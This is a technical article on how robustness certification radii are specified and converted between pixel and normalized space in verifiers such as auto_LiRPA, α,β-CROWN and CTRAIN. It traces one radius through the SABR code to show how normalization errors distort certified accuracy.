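VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verification programs, uses property files that give a lower and an upper bound for every network input instead of a radius. The files, in a format called VNNLIB, also describe what would count as a counterexample. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so its file contains 6,144 input bounds. Separate bounds on each input always describe a box, so they can express an ℓ∞ ball but not an ℓ2 ball.

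The format's bounds apply to whatever the network takes as input. They are in pixel space if normalization is a layer in the network file, and in normalized space otherwise. The format does not require either space, and teams contribute benchmarks with their own networks, so one has to check each image benchmark separately.

On MNIST, checking the bounds for a single black pixel is enough. The table uses a radius of 0.1 and the usual MNIST mean (0.1307) and standard deviation (0.3081).

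| Space | Cut-off at the valid range | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | no | −0.100 | 0.100 |
| Pixel | yes | 0 | 0.100 |
| Normalized | no | −0.749 | −0.100 |
| Normalized | yes | −0.424 | −0.100 |

### How auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN take a radius

The auto_LiRPA library computes bounds on a network's outputs. It offers IBP, CROWN and several tighter methods. α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier built on it.

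In auto_LiRPA, the user attaches a perturbation to the input images by giving a norm and either a radius or lower and upper bounds. The perturbation has no field for a mean or standard deviation, so if the images are normalized, the user's own code has to convert the radius and the valid pixel range.

The library's example scripts handle this step internally. The auto_LiRPA documentation's command for computing the verified error of a released CIFAR-10 network sets the radius to 0.03137254901961, which is 8/255. The TinyImageNet command in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* sets it to 0.003921568627451, or 1/255. Neither command includes a standard deviation. A user who copied either radius into a direct call to the library, with normalized images, would test a radius about four times too small, and might not notice because the natural accuracy would be unchanged.

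The configuration file for α,β-CROWN has fields for the mean and standard deviation, alongside the norm and the radius. For its built-in image datasets, the program uses the same standard deviation to normalize the images and to convert the radius. The defaults are a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who forgets to change them for a network that expects normalized images will probably notice, because the network receives the wrong inputs and its natural accuracy falls.

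A slightly wrong standard deviation is harder to notice, because natural accuracy might drop only a little. Suppose a network was trained on images divided by 0.25, but the configuration file has 0.20. The verifier still tests the correct radius, 8/255 in pixel space, but it gives the network images with 25% more contrast than the training images. The certificates are therefore valid for a classifier that divides by 0.20, which is not the one the paper describes.

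Users can bypass these fields with a custom data loader or a VNNLIB file. A custom loader must return a converted radius, and if it omits the division, the only visible symptom is a better score. With a VNNLIB file, the verifier uses the bounds in the file and cannot check whether they match the radius in the paper.

### A normalization layer or a rescaled radius

Both designs give the same answer when the code is correct. The difference is in what happens after a mistake:

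| Mistake | Normalization layer in the network | Rescaled radius |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the step out | Natural accuracy falls | Certified accuracy rises, natural accuracy stays the same |
| Doing the step twice | Natural accuracy falls | Certified accuracy falls, natural accuracy stays the same |
| Cutting off the ball at 0 and 1 | Correct | The box may not contain the original image |

Clipping a normalized box to [0, 1] makes its certificate invalid. For a black MNIST pixel at a radius of 0.1, both ends of the interval become 0, which corresponds to a dark grey pixel of value 0.13. The verifier would then treat the pixel as fixed at a value outside the range of allowed perturbations.

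The normalization layer is also better for ℓ2 certificates when the colour channels have different standard deviations, because the perturbation set stays a ball. The main advantage of rescaling is that it works with an existing network file that has no such layer.

### One radius from abstract to verifier

Kaulen and colleagues published their code and trained networks, so readers can trace the radius used for their SABR results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

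Their abstract does not name a dataset, norm or radius. The caption of their opening figure gives CIFAR-10 and ε = 2/255. The background section defines the perturbation set as all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, which specifies the ℓ∞ norm but does not clip x to a valid input range. They later explain that their search tunes the factor between the training and test radii, as well as a separate radius for the adversarial attack used in training.

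In the introductory example for *CTRAIN*, RWTH Aachen University's library for certified training, the script sets the radius to 2/255, and the user supplies no mean or standard deviation.

The CTRAIN wrapper keeps 2/255 as the test radius and multiplies it by the tuned factor to get the training radius, so a factor of 1.5 would give 3/255. Before testing, it divides the test radius by the standard deviation stored with the data if the data loader is marked as normalized. The stated 2/255 is therefore a pixel-space radius. Dividing it by typical CIFAR-10 standard deviations gives 0.0318 for red, 0.0323 for green and 0.0299 for blue. CTRAIN's *sabr model wrapper* converts the training radius in the same way.

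The last step before verification is in CTRAIN's *abCROWN*, the interface to α,β-CROWN. A function subtracts the radius from the image and adds it, clips the results to a minimum and maximum, and writes them as bounds in a VNNLIB file. It takes the radius for the bounds and the radius for a comment at the top of the file as separate inputs. If the comment has the pixel-space radius and the bounds use the converted one, the comment will show 0.0078 while most bounds lie about 0.03 from the image, although both numbers correctly describe the same radius on different scales.

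The cut-off is valid only if the minimum and maximum are in normalized units, and CTRAIN's data loaders seem to provide them that way. In an MNIST example, the loader prints a range of −0.424 to 2.821, which is what 0 and 1 become after normalization. The width of that range, about 3.25, is 1/σ, the factor that converts a radius to normalized units. The example's radius of 0.1 therefore becomes about 0.325, which someone reading the code could easily mistake for 0.3, the other standard MNIST radius.

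| Item | Abstract | Main text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | no | ℓ∞ | box bounds, labelled ℓ∞ |
| Test radius | no | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| Scale | no | not in the definition of the ball | pixel space, converted before verification |
| Cut-off | no | none in the definition of the ball | yes, at limits supplied to the function |
| Training radius | no | test radius times a tuned factor | the same, with a default factor of 1 |

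The paper and the code define the cut-off slightly differently. The code's cut-off can only improve the score, and the effect should be small on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

The SABR networks do not all share one training radius, because the search could choose a different factor for each network. CTRAIN's collection *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* contains the 145 released networks, sorted by dataset, architecture, radius and training method. A separate file lists each network's accuracies and experimental details.

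The code can test at the wrong radius in two ways. If someone supplies normalized images but the loader is not marked as normalized, the quick evaluation function applies 2/255 directly, which is only about 0.49/255 in pixel space. The complete verification function has a bug that would make it crash on the same input, because the radius is a plain number and the function requires an array. The crash would prevent an inflated score. The documentation also describes the main radius setting as the value "for training", although the wrapper uses it for testing. A user who enters 3/255 there to train at a larger radius will also test at 3/255 and get a score that is too low for the intended 2/255.

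The documented wrapper uses SMAC3 as its search program, while the current release uses Optuna, so the wrapper is probably older than the code behind the paper. The paper's code may therefore handle the radius differently.

### A complete statement of a radius

For a deterministic ℓ∞ result, five items are enough: the norm, the test radius, the pixel scale, whether the ball is clipped to the valid pixel range, and the training radius. The normalization mean and standard deviation are unnecessary if the radius is in pixel space. For randomized smoothing, the noise level and the allowed probability of error replace the clipping and the training radius.

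The radius is best written as a fraction, which easily avoids rounding error. Rounding 8/255 to 0.031 changes an IBP score by about 0.3 points, which is as large as some of the variation between random seeds. When Mao and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255 with three seeds, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.18 and 0.62 points, depending on the method.

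A paper could cover all five items in one sentence: "For CIFAR-10 images with pixels scaled to [0, 1], we certify a network trained with radius 3/255 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, applied before normalization and clipped to keep pixels in that range."
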